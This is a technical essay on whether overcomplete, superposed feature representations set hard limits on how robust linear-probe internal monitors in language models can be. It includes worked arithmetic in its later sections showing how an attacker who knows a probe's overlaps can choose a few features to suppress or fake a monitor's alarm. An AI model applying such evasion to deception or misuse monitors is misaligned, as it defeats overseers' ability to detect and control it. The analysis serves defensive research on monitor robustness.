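# Do overcomplete representations set hard limits on the robustness of internal monitors?

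## Overlapping features and the monitors that read them

An internal monitor raises an alarm based on the numbers inside a neural network, rather than the text or images that go in and come out. Companies that run large language models use such monitors to catch users who want help with a cyberattack, and researchers hope that similar tools will catch a model that lies. The reliability of these monitors depends partly on how a network stores information about its input. Networks appear to store far more properties than they have numbers to store them in, so the properties overlap, and a monitor for one property also picks up traces of others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Toy Models of Superposition* that an attacker could exploit these traces. If they are right, an important question is whether better training and better monitors could solve the problem, or whether the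 overlap itself sets an upper limit on robustness.

### Features as directions

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a vector of d numbers called its activation. A language model produces one activation per layer for every token (a word or a piece of one). In Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, d is 4,096.

A feature is a property of the input whose value the network stores. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give "is in French" as an example. On the standard account, the linear representation hypothesis, each feature i has a fixed direction a_i in the space of activations, and the activation h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value z_i of its feature:

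h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + … + z_m a_m, or h = Az for short.

Here m is the number of features, z is the vector of their values, and A is the matrix whose columns are their directions. A French sentence about dogs would produce roughly the sum of the French direction, the dog direction, and the directions for whatever else the sentence expresses.

The equation h = Az is an idealisation, so theorems about it apply to a real network only as far as the network fits the equation. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is not a trivial claim. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes models that arrange the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction captures. It also reports that current inventories of features leave part of the activations unexplained.

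A probe is a small trained function that reads one property from the activation. The simplest kind is linear: it multiplies each of the d numbers by a weight and adds up the results. With b_i for the vector of weights, the reading is the inner product ⟨b_i, h⟩. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, put the sum above in place of h, which splits the reading in two:

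⟨b_i, h⟩ = z_i⟨b_i, a_i⟩ + Σ_{j≠i} z_j⟨b_i, a_j⟩.

The first term, which is the one the designer wants, is the value of feature i times the overlap between the probe and that feature's direction. The designer can scale this overlap to 1. The remaining terms are interference from the other active features. Each such feature j adds its value times the overlap between its direction and the probe, which raises the reading if the overlap is positive and lowers it if the overlap is negative.

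With few enough features, a designer can remove the interference even when the feature directions overlap. Garg and colleagues draw "cat" and "happy" directions that are not perpendicular in a plane, then choose a cat probe perpendicular to the happy direction and a happy probe perpendicular to the cat direction. Both probes return exact values. Overlap between a probe and the other features' directions therefore causes interference, rather than overlap between the feature directions.

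However, the trick cannot remove the interference from all m probes at once when m is larger than d. That would require the m-by-m matrix of overlaps ⟨b_i, a_j⟩ to have ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and such a matrix has rank m. But each overlap is an inner product of vectors with d entries, so the rank cannot exceed d. A representation with more features than dimensions is called overcomplete, or "in superposition", and the ratio m/d measures how overcomplete it is.

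The amount of interference depends largely on two further quantities, coherence and sparsity. Coherence, written μ, is the largest overlap in absolute value between any two feature directions of length one. Sparsity means that at most k of the m features are active (nonzero) on any one input. If each probe is its feature's own direction and no feature value exceeds 1 in absolute value, then at most k other features contribute at most μ each, so the interference is at most kμ.

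The running example is a layer with d = 4,096, the width of Llama 3 8B, and m = 1,000,000 features. Its overcompleteness ratio is about 244. The million is an assumption, since nobody has counted a language model's features, but Llama 3 8B's vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens is alone about thirty times its width. If the layer's coherence μ were 0.05 and k = 20 features were active, the overlaps could add up to kμ = 1, as much as a fully active feature contributes to its own reading. On most inputs the overlaps would have mixed signs and largely cancel, but an attacker would look for inputs on which they do not.

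### Three features in a plane

The smallest instructive case has two dimensions and three features. Shi and colleagues represent the features as unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is −1/2. Small networks also reach this arrangement in training. Suppose the features take values of zero or more, each probe is its feature's own direction, and negative readings are clipped to zero.

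| Feature values | Activation | Readings | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| (1, 2, 0) | (0, 1.73) | 0, 1.5, −1.5 | 0, 1.5, 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, at any strength, the other two probes return negative numbers. Clipping those numbers to zero makes all three readings exact, so in this case the plane holds three features without error.

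Once two features are active, they interfere. At equal strength, each reads at half its value. If feature 2 is twice as strong as feature 1, its interference cancels feature 1's signal, and the probe for feature 1 returns zero even though the feature is active. No other linear probe can detect feature 1 at all strengths either. When feature 1 is active, alone or with one other feature, the activation can point anywhere within a 240-degree range, but a weighted sum with a threshold can only pick out a half-plane, which spans 180 degrees.

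A nonlinear decoder can still recover the feature values. If at most two features are active and none is negative, each point in the plane corresponds to exactly one combination of feature values. For instance, (0, 1.73) can only be one unit of feature 1 plus two units of feature 2. A decoder that searches for this combination recovers the feature that the linear probe missed.

When all three features are active at equal strength, however, their directions sum to the zero vector, which is also the activation when no feature is active. Both inputs produce the same pair of numbers, so no function of those numbers, linear or nonlinear, can give different outputs for them.

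### What a monitor is for

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes monitors built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work contributed to probes now running on the public versions of the company's Gemini model. In the simplest design, a linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activation at each token of the user's prompt, at one layer near the middle of the network. The monitor averages these sums over the prompt, adds a constant and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the system can intervene instead of letting the model continue with its answer. Using a second language model to check every conversation could double the cost, whereas a probe adds almost nothing because it uses activations the model has already computed.

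Monitors can be used to detect misuse, but UK AISI's *Interpretability*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, focuses mainly on deception by the model itself. Internal access is appealing for this purpose because it might work even if the model can lie convincingly when questioned.

Either kind of monitor can flag something harmless (a false positive) or miss something harmful (a false negative). Raising τ reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Kramár and colleagues give the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic when they set the threshold. Their subject is difficult because a request to attack a system looks much like a request to defend it.

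Negative interference in the reading equation can push a harmful prompt's score below τ, causing a false negative, and positive interference can push a harmless prompt's score above it, causing a false alarm. Most attackers want the false negative, but some may also benefit from false alarms, since many of them would give the operator a reason to raise the threshold.

### Four attackers

A monitor's robustness is always relative to an attacker with particular capabilities. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attackers by what they can do and what they know. For overlapping features, it helps to distinguish four kinds of attacker, each with more freedom than the one before.

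The *input attacker* can change only the text or the pixels. For images, researchers usually limit the size of the change so that a person would still give the picture the same label. This attacker can change the activations only through the network's earlier layers, so it is limited to activations that some actual input can produce.

The *query attacker* can also submit a series of inputs, choosing each one based on whether the monitor raised an alarm or what score it gave for earlier ones. Vassilev lists query access among the standard attacker capabilities. Anyone with an account on a public chatbot has at least some form of it, because they can see when a request is blocked.

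The *sparse attacker* chooses directly which k features are active, without going through an input. It picks the k features with the largest same-sign overlaps with the probe, so that their contributions in the reading equation add up instead of cancelling. A uniform guarantee bounds the error on every allowed input, so it holds against this attacker.

The *dense attacker* may also shift all m features slightly, which breaks the sparsity condition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe how these shifts can add up to a large change in the target's reading, even though each contributes a negligible amount. In the standing example, suppose every feature overlaps by 0.01 with a probe of length one, and the attacker moves each of the million features by 0.001 in the more damaging direction. The reading then moves by 10, which is ten times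 the signal of a fully active feature.

The output of a probe of length one can change by 10 only if the activation moves by at least 10. Although the shift along each feature is tiny, the total shift is enormous for the layer. A limit on how far an attacker can move the activation therefore also limits how much the probe's output can change, however many features there are.

A proof that a monitor withstands the sparse attacker also covers the input attacker and the query attacker, provided that real inputs never activate more than k features. A successful attack by the sparse attacker doesn't show that the other two can succeed, because the combination of features it used may not correspond to any sentence that someone could write.

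### The 2022 conjecture and the meaning of a hard limit

Elhage and colleagues explain their conjecture using one row of the overlap table. In a network without superposition, the row for the most important feature is (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so only that feature affects its reading. With superposition, the row is more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is small. Each ε gives an attacker a way to change the reading by changing an unrelated feature. Elhage and colleagues add that more training data may not help, because for sparse features the overlapping arrangement can be the best one the network could learn.

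"Toy Models of Superposition" reports a small experiment supporting the idea that superposition contributes to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person would judge them the same, yet a network gets them wrong. The paper leaves open how much superposition contributes in practice, and good explanations that don't involve superposition already existed.

Later work explains that this weakness might go unnoticed in ordinary use because few features are active together on natural inputs, which keeps interference small. Gorton and Lewis point out that a network can suppress small amounts of interference by subtracting a constant from each reading, but this works only while the total interference stays below that constant. Stevinson and colleagues note that an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produces. They hold that superposition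 is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, so a network without overlap could still be fragile for other reasons.

All of this concerns the network's own outputs. A monitor is in a similar position, with its threshold acting as the subtracted constant, but it is less constrained than the network's later layers. Its designer can choose the probe after training, use something more powerful than a weighted sum, and read several layers.

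A hard limit is a bound that no training method or monitor design can beat, for given values of d, m and k and a given attacker. Three features in a plane face such a limit if all three can be active at once. For example, if the first two directions are at right angles and the third is midway between them, the third feature alone at strength 1.41 produces the same activation as the first two together, each at strength 1. Whenever there are more features than dimensions, two different sets of feature values produce the same activation, however the directions are arranged. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, though, the two colliding inputs may need thousands of active features between them, so this limit matters only against an attacker who can activate that many.

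Weaker results can look like hard limits. The linear probe in the plane returned zero for an active feature, but a search recovered the value, so the failure was specific to linear probes. Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, linear probes need many more dimensions than a search does to handle the same number of active features. Shi and colleagues add that two bounds that seem to conflict often assume different decoders, input distributions or error tolerances.

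Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes, trained on short prompts, did badly on long ones. They largely fixed this by changing how the probe combines its readings across tokens. An attack that defeats today's probes may likewise be exploiting a fixable flaw in their design rather than a hard limit set by overcomplete representations.

The rank argument shows that some of the million probes in the standing example must suffer interference, but not that the monitor's probe is one of them. Training could in principle keep one direction perpendicular to all the others, which would use one of the 4,096 dimensions and leave the remaining 999,999 features to share the rest. Elhage and colleagues saw small networks do this for their most important features when the features were only moderately sparse. The geometry also allows this for a property such as deceit, but someone would have to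 find a way to train it.

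## Theorems on linear probes that must work for every input

With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, at least some of the million probes must be subject to interference. Geometry determines the minimum amount. L. R. Welch studied the same problem in 1974 for signals in multichannel communication, and found a lower limit on the similarity between the two most similar signals in a set. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) derives this limit from the rank of a matrix, and the derivation applies directly to feature directions.

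### The smallest possible coherence

Give every feature direction length one and collect the overlaps in the m-by-m matrix AᵀA, whose entry in row i and column j is ⟨a_i, a_j⟩. The diagonal entries all equal 1, so they sum to m. The rank is at most d, so the matrix has at most d nonzero eigenvalues. None of them is negative, and they also sum to m. The sum of their squares is smallest when each equals m/d, which makes it m²/d. For a symmetric matrix this is also the sum of all the squared entries. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves

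Σ_{i≠j} ⟨a_i, a_j⟩² ≥ m²/d − m = m(m − d)/d.

The matrix has m(m − 1) entries off the diagonal, and the largest of their squares is at least the average. Hence

μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))),

which is the Welch bound. For three features in a plane it equals 1/2, so the 120-degree arrangement has the lowest coherence possible. For the standing example it equals about 0.0156. Once m is much larger than d, the bound stays close to 1/√d (here 1/64), so going from a million features to a billion would barely raise it.

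A set of directions reaches the bound only if every pair overlaps equally and all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. Datta and colleagues note that such sets exist only for certain combinations of m and d, and never with more than d² directions. The bound is therefore optimistic for a real layer.

The derivation uses AᵀA, so each feature's own direction serves as its probe. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove that the same bound on the average holds for any choice of m linear probes, provided that each has an overlap of 1 with its own feature. The matrix of overlaps ⟨b_i, a_j⟩ still has rank at most d and a diagonal that sums to m, which is enough to prove the bound. Without the overlap condition, a designer could make the interference look tiny by shrinking every probe, but the signal would shrink by the same factor.

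However, the average overlap can be low even when some pairs of features overlap completely. Borobia and colleagues give the example of placing several features on each of a set of perpendicular axes. With 244 features on each of 4,096 axes, the total squared overlap is as small as it can be for that many features. Yet two features on the same axis produce identical activations, so no monitor of any kind can tell them apart.

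### A guarantee from coherence

Low enough coherence does guarantee that probes work when each probe is its feature's own direction. Interference is then at most kμ, as noted earlier. Suppose that features are either off (0) or on (1) and that each probe's threshold is 0.5. Borobia and colleagues show that every probe then gives the right answer on every input with at most k active features, as long as kμ + ν < 0.5, where ν is the largest change that noise can cause in any reading.

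Without noise, the guarantee covers the following numbers of active features in the standing example.

| Feature directions | Coherence μ | Largest k with kμ < 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At the Welch bound | 0.0156 | 32 |
| With the coherence assumed earlier | 0.05 | 9 |
| Random | about 0.12 | 4 |

The value for random directions comes from a bound by Garg and colleagues, which puts the coherence of a million such directions below 0.121 with a probability of at least 90 percent. Random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, which is almost the lowest possible. But their coherence is nearly eight times the Welch bound, because coherence is the largest overlap among about 500 billion pairs.

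The guarantee holds against the sparse attacker, and it tolerates some additional error when few features are active. At the Welch bound, 16 active features can shift a probe's reading by at most 0.25, so noise or an extra perturbation from an attacker can shift it by almost another 0.25 without making any probe give a wrong answer.

If kμ exceeds 0.5, the guarantee no longer holds, but the probes may still work. The sum reaches kμ only when k features all overlap with the same probe by the maximum amount and with the same sign, which rarely happens with random directions. For a typical probe among a million random directions, an attacker needs roughly eight well-chosen features to push the reading past 0.5, although the guarantee stops at four.

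Better probes can also give accurate readings from a representation with high coherence, as in the earlier "cat" and "happy" example. Shi and colleagues point out that the Welch bound restricts what coherence can certify. Using coherence to guarantee an error of at most ε requires a width of order k²/ε², but a different choice of probes, or a different proof, might require far less. Ruling that out takes a theorem about every arrangement of directions and every set of linear probes.

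### Representing a feature and reading it

Garg and colleagues supply such a theorem. They begin by separating two claims that earlier writers, including Elhage and colleagues, had often treated as one. *Linear representation* is the equation h = Az. *Linear accessibility* is a condition on the probes. It holds if every feature i has a probe b_i with

|⟨b_i, Az⟩ − z_i| < ε

for every allowed z, meaning every z with at most k nonzero values, all between −1 and 1.

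They then look for the smallest d at which some A and some set of probes satisfy this condition. The choices come in the same order as in a contest where a designer chooses all the directions and probes, and then the sparse attacker, who knows them, chooses the input. A lower bound on d therefore applies to every network, however it was trained. An upper bound shows only that a good arrangement exists, and training may never produce it.

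The upper bound is d = O(k² log m), so for fixed ε, some constant multiple of k² log m dimensions is enough. The proof uses random directions whose entries are all +1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap of two such directions is an average of d random signs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such averages are from zero, shows that the overlap exceeds μ in absolute value with probability at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). The sum of these probabilities over all pairs is less than m² exp(−dμ²/2). This sum is below 1 once d reaches 4 ln(m)/μ², so at least one choice of signs has coherence no greater than μ. Setting μ = ε/k makes the coherence guarantee apply and gives a sufficient width of 4k² ln(m)/ε².

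At ε = 0.5 and m = 1,000,000, this width is about 3,500 dimensions for four active features and about 88,000 for twenty. The total number of features matters much less, because squaring it from a million to a trillion only doubles the width. The number of linearly readable features a layer can hold therefore grows exponentially with its width, provided that few are active at once.

The lower bound nearly matches. If ε > √5 · k^(3/2)/√m, then

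d = Ω_ε((k²/log k) · log(m/k)),

so the width must be at least some constant, which depends on ε, times the expression in brackets. For a million features and an error of 0.5, the condition on ε holds up to k = 36. Shi and colleagues state the scope more narrowly: ε is fixed below 1/2, m is large, and k is at least 2 and grows no faster than log m. Nonlinear decoders can manage with a width roughly proportional to k, so the nearly quadratic cost comes from insisting on linear probes.

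### Why linear probes need so many dimensions

The proof shows that if d is too small, some probe has k interfering features that all shift its reading the same way. An example with k = 20, ε = 0.5 and a million features illustrates the steps.

Suppose that all the probes meet the accuracy condition. Then ⟨b_i, a_i⟩ must lie between 0.5 and 1.5, because the probe for feature i has to be accurate on an input where only that feature is active. When feature i is off and 20 others are fully on, the probe must return less than 0.5 in absolute value. It will fail if each of those 20 features overlaps with it by more than ε/k = 0.025 in absolute value and all the overlaps have the same sign. Any 40 features with overlaps this large include at least 20 whose overlaps have the same sign, so it is enough to find 40.

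The search for the 40 interferers begins with the fact that a matrix must have high rank if its diagonal entries are much larger than all the others. Alon surveys uses of this fact in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) states a simple version, which follows from the argument behind the Welch bound: a symmetric n-by-n matrix with ones on the diagonal and entries of absolute value at most t elsewhere has rank at least n/(1 + t²(n − 1)). This lower bound levels off at 1/t² as n grows, so for t = 0.05 it never requires more than 400 dimensions.

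Garg and colleagues use a stronger version from a 2003 paper by Alon. It also covers nonsymmetric matrices, and it gives a rank of at least a constant times log n/(t² log(1/t)) for t between 1/√n and 1/2. The factor log n comes from raising every entry of the matrix to a power p before comparing rank and trace. This leaves the 1s on the diagonal unchanged and makes the small entries much smaller, while increasing the rank by only a limited amount. Datta and colleagues use the same method to derive Welch's further bounds. These add nothing to the standing example, because the next one takes effect only above about 8.4 million features.

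Applying Alon's result once to the full table of a million probes and a million features would reveal just one large overlap, but the attacker needs many on the same probe. So Garg and colleagues apply it to every subset of r = m/(4k + 1) features, about 12,346 in the example, keeping only the rows and columns of the table that belong to those features. The smaller table still has rank at most d. If d is too small for a table of that size, the table must contain an overlap above 0.025 between one feature's probe and another feature's direction, so every group of 12,346 features contains at least one interfering pair.

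The proof then uses a graph with a point for each feature and a line between any two features that interfere in this way. Every group of r points contains at least one line. Turán's theorem, a classical result about graphs, gives the minimum number of lines in such a graph, which here is m²/(2r) − m/2 = 2km, or 40 million. Each line corresponds to at least one large overlap in the table, so at least one of the table's million rows has 40 or more large overlaps.

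That row belongs to a probe with 40 interferers, at least 20 of which have the same sign. Switching on those 20 while the probe's own feature is off moves the reading by more than 20 × 0.025 = 0.5, which contradicts the assumed accuracy. A sparse attacker with full knowledge would choose this input.

### Thresholds, activation functions and correlated directions

A monitor usually has to decide whether a property is present, without reporting its exact strength. Garg and colleagues prove that this easier task still requires a width of Ω((k²/log k) · log(m/k)) when features are either 0 or 1 and k < √m. They require only that each probe's reading exceed a threshold, which may differ between probes, exactly when its feature is active. The proof is almost the same as the one for recovering exact strengths. After scaling, a probe returns 1 when only its own feature is active, so its threshold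 must be below 1. If k other features each add more than 1/k, their total exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm.

Adding a constant to the reading and passing it through an increasing activation function does not change the bound either. An increasing function preserves order, so if its outputs are higher for every input with the feature than for every input without it, the weighted sums were too, and a threshold on those sums would have separated the inputs.

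The simplest monitor that Kramár and colleagues describe is in this class, because averaging weighted sums over the tokens of a prompt gives the same result as one weighted sum of the average activation. Averaging also affects k, since the average activation contains every feature active on any token, though at reduced strength. A long prompt may therefore give an attacker more features to use than any single token does.

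The theorem restricts the probes more than the feature directions. Each probe must be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features, but the feature directions themselves can be almost the same. Garg and colleagues construct an example from a set of nearly perpendicular vectors c_1, …, c_m, a* and b*. They set a_i = c_i + λa* and b_i = c_i + λb*, so all the features share the large component λa* and all the probes share λb*. Since a* and b* are nearly perpendicular, these shared components hardly affect the readings.

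With λ = 3, any two feature directions have an overlap of about 0.9 once scaled to length one, and a feature's overlap with its own probe is only about 0.1. The probes still work, but the bound on interference grows by a factor of 16, so the same guarantee requires 256 times as many dimensions. Strong correlations between feature directions in a real model therefore do not imply that linear probes for those features must fail.

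This freedom makes the probes less robust to noise. The probes in the example have a length of about 3.2, so an attacker who can move the activation freely needs to move it by only about 0.32 to change a reading by 1. With a probe of length 1, the attacker would need to move it by 1. Garg and colleagues also show that if directions and probes both have lengths close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each probe must nearly coincide with its feature's direction, and the directions of different features must be nearly perpendicular.

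### From a million probes to one monitor

The lower bound applies to a system in which each of the m features has a working probe. That requirement suits an operator who wants to be able to monitor any property the network stores, including ones nobody has thought of yet. It suits an operator less well if they already know which property they want to monitor. The proof does not show which probes have the 40 million overlaps, so they could all belong to probes that nobody uses.

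The bound is also hard to apply to a particular model because Garg and colleagues do not give a value for its constant, α. It is α · ((1 − ε)k/ε)² · ln(m/(4k + 1))/ln((1 − ε)k/ε). If α were 1, twenty active features at an error of 0.5 would require about 1,260 dimensions, and 36 features, the most that the condition on ε allows, would require about 3,200. A layer with 4,096 dimensions would be wide enough for both. The theorem shows how the required width grows, but not that Llama 3 8B, or any other particular model, is too narrow.

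Borobia and colleagues prove a result that comes closer to describing a single monitor and states all its constants. It uses leverage, h_i = a_iᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹a_i, which measures how independent feature i's direction, a_i, is of the other features' directions. Leverage lies between 0 and 1. When it is 1, no combination of the other directions can reproduce a_i, and some probe reads the feature without interference. When it is low, small amounts of many other features can together reproduce a_i.

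For a probe scaled to have an overlap of 1 with its own feature, the minimum sum of squared overlaps with all other features is 1/h_i − 1, where h_i is the feature's leverage. If the feature directions span all d dimensions, the leverages add up to d, so the average in the standing example is 4,096/1,000,000, or about 0.004. The minimum sum for a feature with average leverage is about 243, which gives the Welch bound again when averaged over a million features. For a feature with a leverage of 0.5, the minimum sum is only 1.

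Low leverage also limits how many features can be active before linear probes fail. For h_i ≤ 1/2, Borobia and colleagues show that no weighted sum with a threshold can detect feature i on every input once k reaches

1 + √((m − 1)h_i/(1 − h_i)).

If a linear probe's readings are above its threshold for each of several activations, they are also above it for any average of those activations, and the same holds for readings below the threshold. When leverage is low, some average of activations that contain feature i equals some average of activations that do not. To classify every input correctly, the probe would have to place that shared average on both sides of its threshold, which is impossible. This can happen even when all the individual activations are distinct, so a nonlinear decoder might still tell them apart.

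At least one feature has leverage no higher than the average. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this means that by k = 66 active features there is at least one feature that no linear probe can read correctly for every input, however the features are arranged. When m is much larger than d, the limit is close to √d + 1, so d must grow roughly as k², as in the bound of Garg and colleagues but without their factor that grows with m. For a feature with a leverage of 0.5, the formula guarantees failure only at k = 1,001, so the limit on a monitor depends heavily on which feature it reads. The formula can also overestimate the limit. In one case it predicted failure at 11 active features, but the actual limit was 4.

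Borobia and colleagues applied the test to 40 published matrices. Sixteen came from the weights of a language model, and 24 came from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each matrix had a threshold number of active features at which at least one feature was certain to be lost, and these thresholds ranged from 13 to 45. For matrices of random directions of the same size, the threshold was 4 to 40 features higher. Some of the dictionaries allow 64 features to be active at once, which is above their threshold. The lost feature may be unimportant, though, because the test also counts dictionary entries that never become active on real text.

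All these limits concern the worst allowed combination of features. Vompa (2026) proves in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that a width proportional to k log m is enough for linear probes if the directions are random and the active features are chosen independently of them.

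## Random inputs compared with chosen inputs

Vompa's bound grows with k instead of k² because it doesn't cover attackers who know the feature directions. In the running example with 20 active features, such an attacker can cause about 19 times as much interference as a typical random input.

### A bound for inputs chosen blindly

Vompa takes the m feature directions to be independent random vectors of length one, with each feature's own direction as its probe. At most k features are active, with values between −1 and 1, and neither the choice of features nor their values may depend on the directions. Without noise, all m probes then have errors below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

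d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

For k = 20, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, a million features need about 3,060 dimensions, so a layer with 4,096 is wide enough. The coherence guarantee required about 88,000 for the same k. Both figures assume that an active feature is fully on. A monitor that must detect its feature at half strength can tolerate errors only up to 0.25, and halving ε quadruples the width in Vompa's formula to about 12,200.

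In the proof, the interference on a probe is a sum of at most k overlaps between random directions, each multiplied by a value no greater than 1 in absolute value. Each overlap has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is at most √(k/d). Vompa proves that the interference on one probe reaches t with probability at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2k)). Summing this bound over all m probes and requiring the total to be at most δ gives the formula.

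With random inputs, the interference is of order √(k/d) because overlaps with opposite signs partly cancel, so the width d only has to grow in proportion to k to keep the interference constant. An attacker who finds k overlaps with the same sign gets no cancellation. The interference is then of order k/√d, and keeping it constant requires a width proportional to k².

The same k² appears if Vompa's formula has to cover every set of active features at once. A million features contain about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ sets of twenty. Allowing for a failure on any of them adds the natural logarithm of that number, 234, to the formula's logarithmic term, which was 19. This raises the required width from about 3,060 to about 40,500. The added logarithm grows almost in proportion to k, and the formula multiplies it by k, so the width grows roughly as k².

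In signal processing, all recovery guarantees based on coherence alone require a width that grows quadratically with k, which *Uncertainty relations and sparse signal recovery* (2018) calls the "square-root bottleneck". If the signals or measurement matrices are random, the required width grows as k log m instead, but the guarantee holds only with high probability.

A trained layer's directions are fixed, but results similar to those for random directions hold if the active features are random instead. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) contains a proof that comparing each reading with a threshold finds the whole active set with high probability, even when k is of order d/log d. The proof requires that the matrix A have low coherence, that it stretch vectors by only a limited amount, and that the active set be drawn uniformly at random. It doesn't specify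 its constants, so it gives no number for the standing example.

Vompa also tested the formula on simulated layers with 64 to 512 dimensions and 512 to 4,096 features. Each trial switched on between 2 and 24 random features at strength 1, and each combination of settings had 40,000 trials. As failures became rarer, the measured failure rate approached a bell-curve estimate that never exceeds the proved bound. Vompa compared the measured and estimated rates only where at least 100 trials had failed, so the tests don't cover failure rates below 0.25 percent. The results support the formula for random inputs in small layers, but the tests included no attacker, and Vompa describes the connection to real language models as speculative.

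### Twenty random features and twenty chosen ones

Suppose that 20 features are active at strength 1, the probe's own feature is off, and the monitor raises an alarm at 0.5. With 4,096 dimensions, each overlap has a standard deviation of 1/64. If the 20 features are random, typical interference is √20/64, or about 0.07, so the threshold is more than seven standard deviations away. The probability that this one probe is off by 0.5 or more is at most

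2 exp(−4,096 × 0.5²/(2 × 20)) = 2 exp(−25.6) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

Even the probability that any of the million probes fails is at most about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

An attacker who can look up the probe's overlaps can instead choose the 20 largest. A million random overlaps closely follow a bell curve, so the largest should be about 4.86 standard deviations above zero, or 0.076, and the twentieth largest about 4.1, or 0.064. The top 20 average about 4.33 standard deviations, so together they contribute 20 × 4.33/64, or about 1.35. The monitor then gives a higher reading than it would for its own feature at full strength.

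| Active features | Typical interference from random features | Interference from the best-aligned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.076 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.044 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.070 | 1.35 |

In the table, seven well-chosen features fall just short of the threshold on a typical probe, which is why the earlier figure was eight. If feature values can be negative, the attacker can also set features with strongly negative overlaps to −1. Seven features are then enough, with a total of about 0.51, and 20 reach about 1.40. It would take about 1,000 random features for typical interference to reach 0.5.

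An attacker can use the same arithmetic to hide an active feature. When the monitored feature is fully on, adding the eight features with the most negative overlaps lowers its reading from 1 to about 0.44, which is below the threshold. Adding nineteen such features lowers it to about −0.29, which is less than the reading for an empty input.

Most of the attacker's advantage comes from choosing which features are active, rather than their values. If the 20 features are random and the attacker can choose only their signs, the overlaps add up to about 20 × 0.8/64, or 0.25. This is more than three times the typical interference but only half the threshold. *Two are better than one* (2011) similarly describes guarantees for a simple thresholding method that hold for arbitrary nonzero values, but only for most sets of active features.

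By a bell-curve estimate, about one in a trillion random sets of 20 features shifts a given probe by more than 0.5. A billion random tests would therefore probably find none. But there are 4 × 10¹⁰¹ sets in total, so an attacker still has more than 10⁸⁹ such sets to choose from. Good performance on random inputs, however extensive the testing, is no evidence that the monitor can withstand a sparse attacker.

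The attacker needs to know something about the overlaps. Vompa's bound applies to someone who picks 20 features without knowing anything about the directions, whatever their reasons. Keeping the probe secret therefore helps for as long as the attacker cannot work out which features affect it.

### Small shifts in every feature

A dense attacker, who can shift all m features slightly, does not have to find a few features with large overlaps. The damage depends instead on the sum of all the squared overlaps with the probe. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, use this sum to define a feature's capacity. For directions of length one, it is

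C_i = 1/Σ_j ⟨a_i, a_j⟩².

The sum includes the overlap of a_i with itself, which is 1. Capacity is therefore 1 if the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and it falls towards 0 as the overlaps grow. Scherlis and colleagues interpret capacity as the fraction of a dimension devoted to the feature. Each of the three features at 120 degrees in the plane has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3, so their capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions in the plane.

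Capacity determines how much damage a small change can do. When a feature's own direction serves as its probe, the reading multiplies each feature value by its overlap and adds up the results. If the attacker changes the list of feature values by a vector of length η, the reading can change by at most η times the length of the row of overlaps. That length is 1/√C_i, so the largest possible change is

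η/√C_i.

The attacker reaches this maximum by shifting every feature in proportion to its overlap with the probe.

Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities of all m features add up to at most d. Each probe has a row of m overlaps, one for each feature, and all these rows lie in a space of at most d dimensions because the activation has only d numbers. If each row is scaled to length one, the squared i-th entry of the row for feature i is C_i. This entry is at most the squared length of the projection of the i-th coordinate unit vector onto that space. The squared lengths of all m projections add up to the dimension of the space, which is at most d.

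If a million features share 4,096 dimensions equally, each has a capacity of about 0.004, and the amplification factor 1/√C_i is √(m/d) = 1,000/64, or about 15.6. A change of length 0.032 in the feature values can therefore move a reading by 0.5. When that change is spread over a million features, it shifts a typical one by only about 0.00003. The sparse attacker makes a much larger change, of length √8 or about 2.8, by switching eight features from 0 to 1.

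The amplification occurs between the feature values and the activation. With capacity shared equally, the change of length 0.032 in the feature values moves the activation by 0.5. The factor of 15.6 therefore matters only if the attacker is limited in how much they can change the feature values. A limit on the change in the activation already caps the change in the reading.

A different probe may reduce the amplification for an individual feature. Scherlis and colleagues give a second definition of capacity, which equals the leverage from the previous section. For the best linear probe, leverage replaces C_i in the formula, and it is never smaller than C_i. But the leverages also add up to at most d, so if all features have equal leverage, the amplification is still at least 15.6.

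### A dimension for one feature

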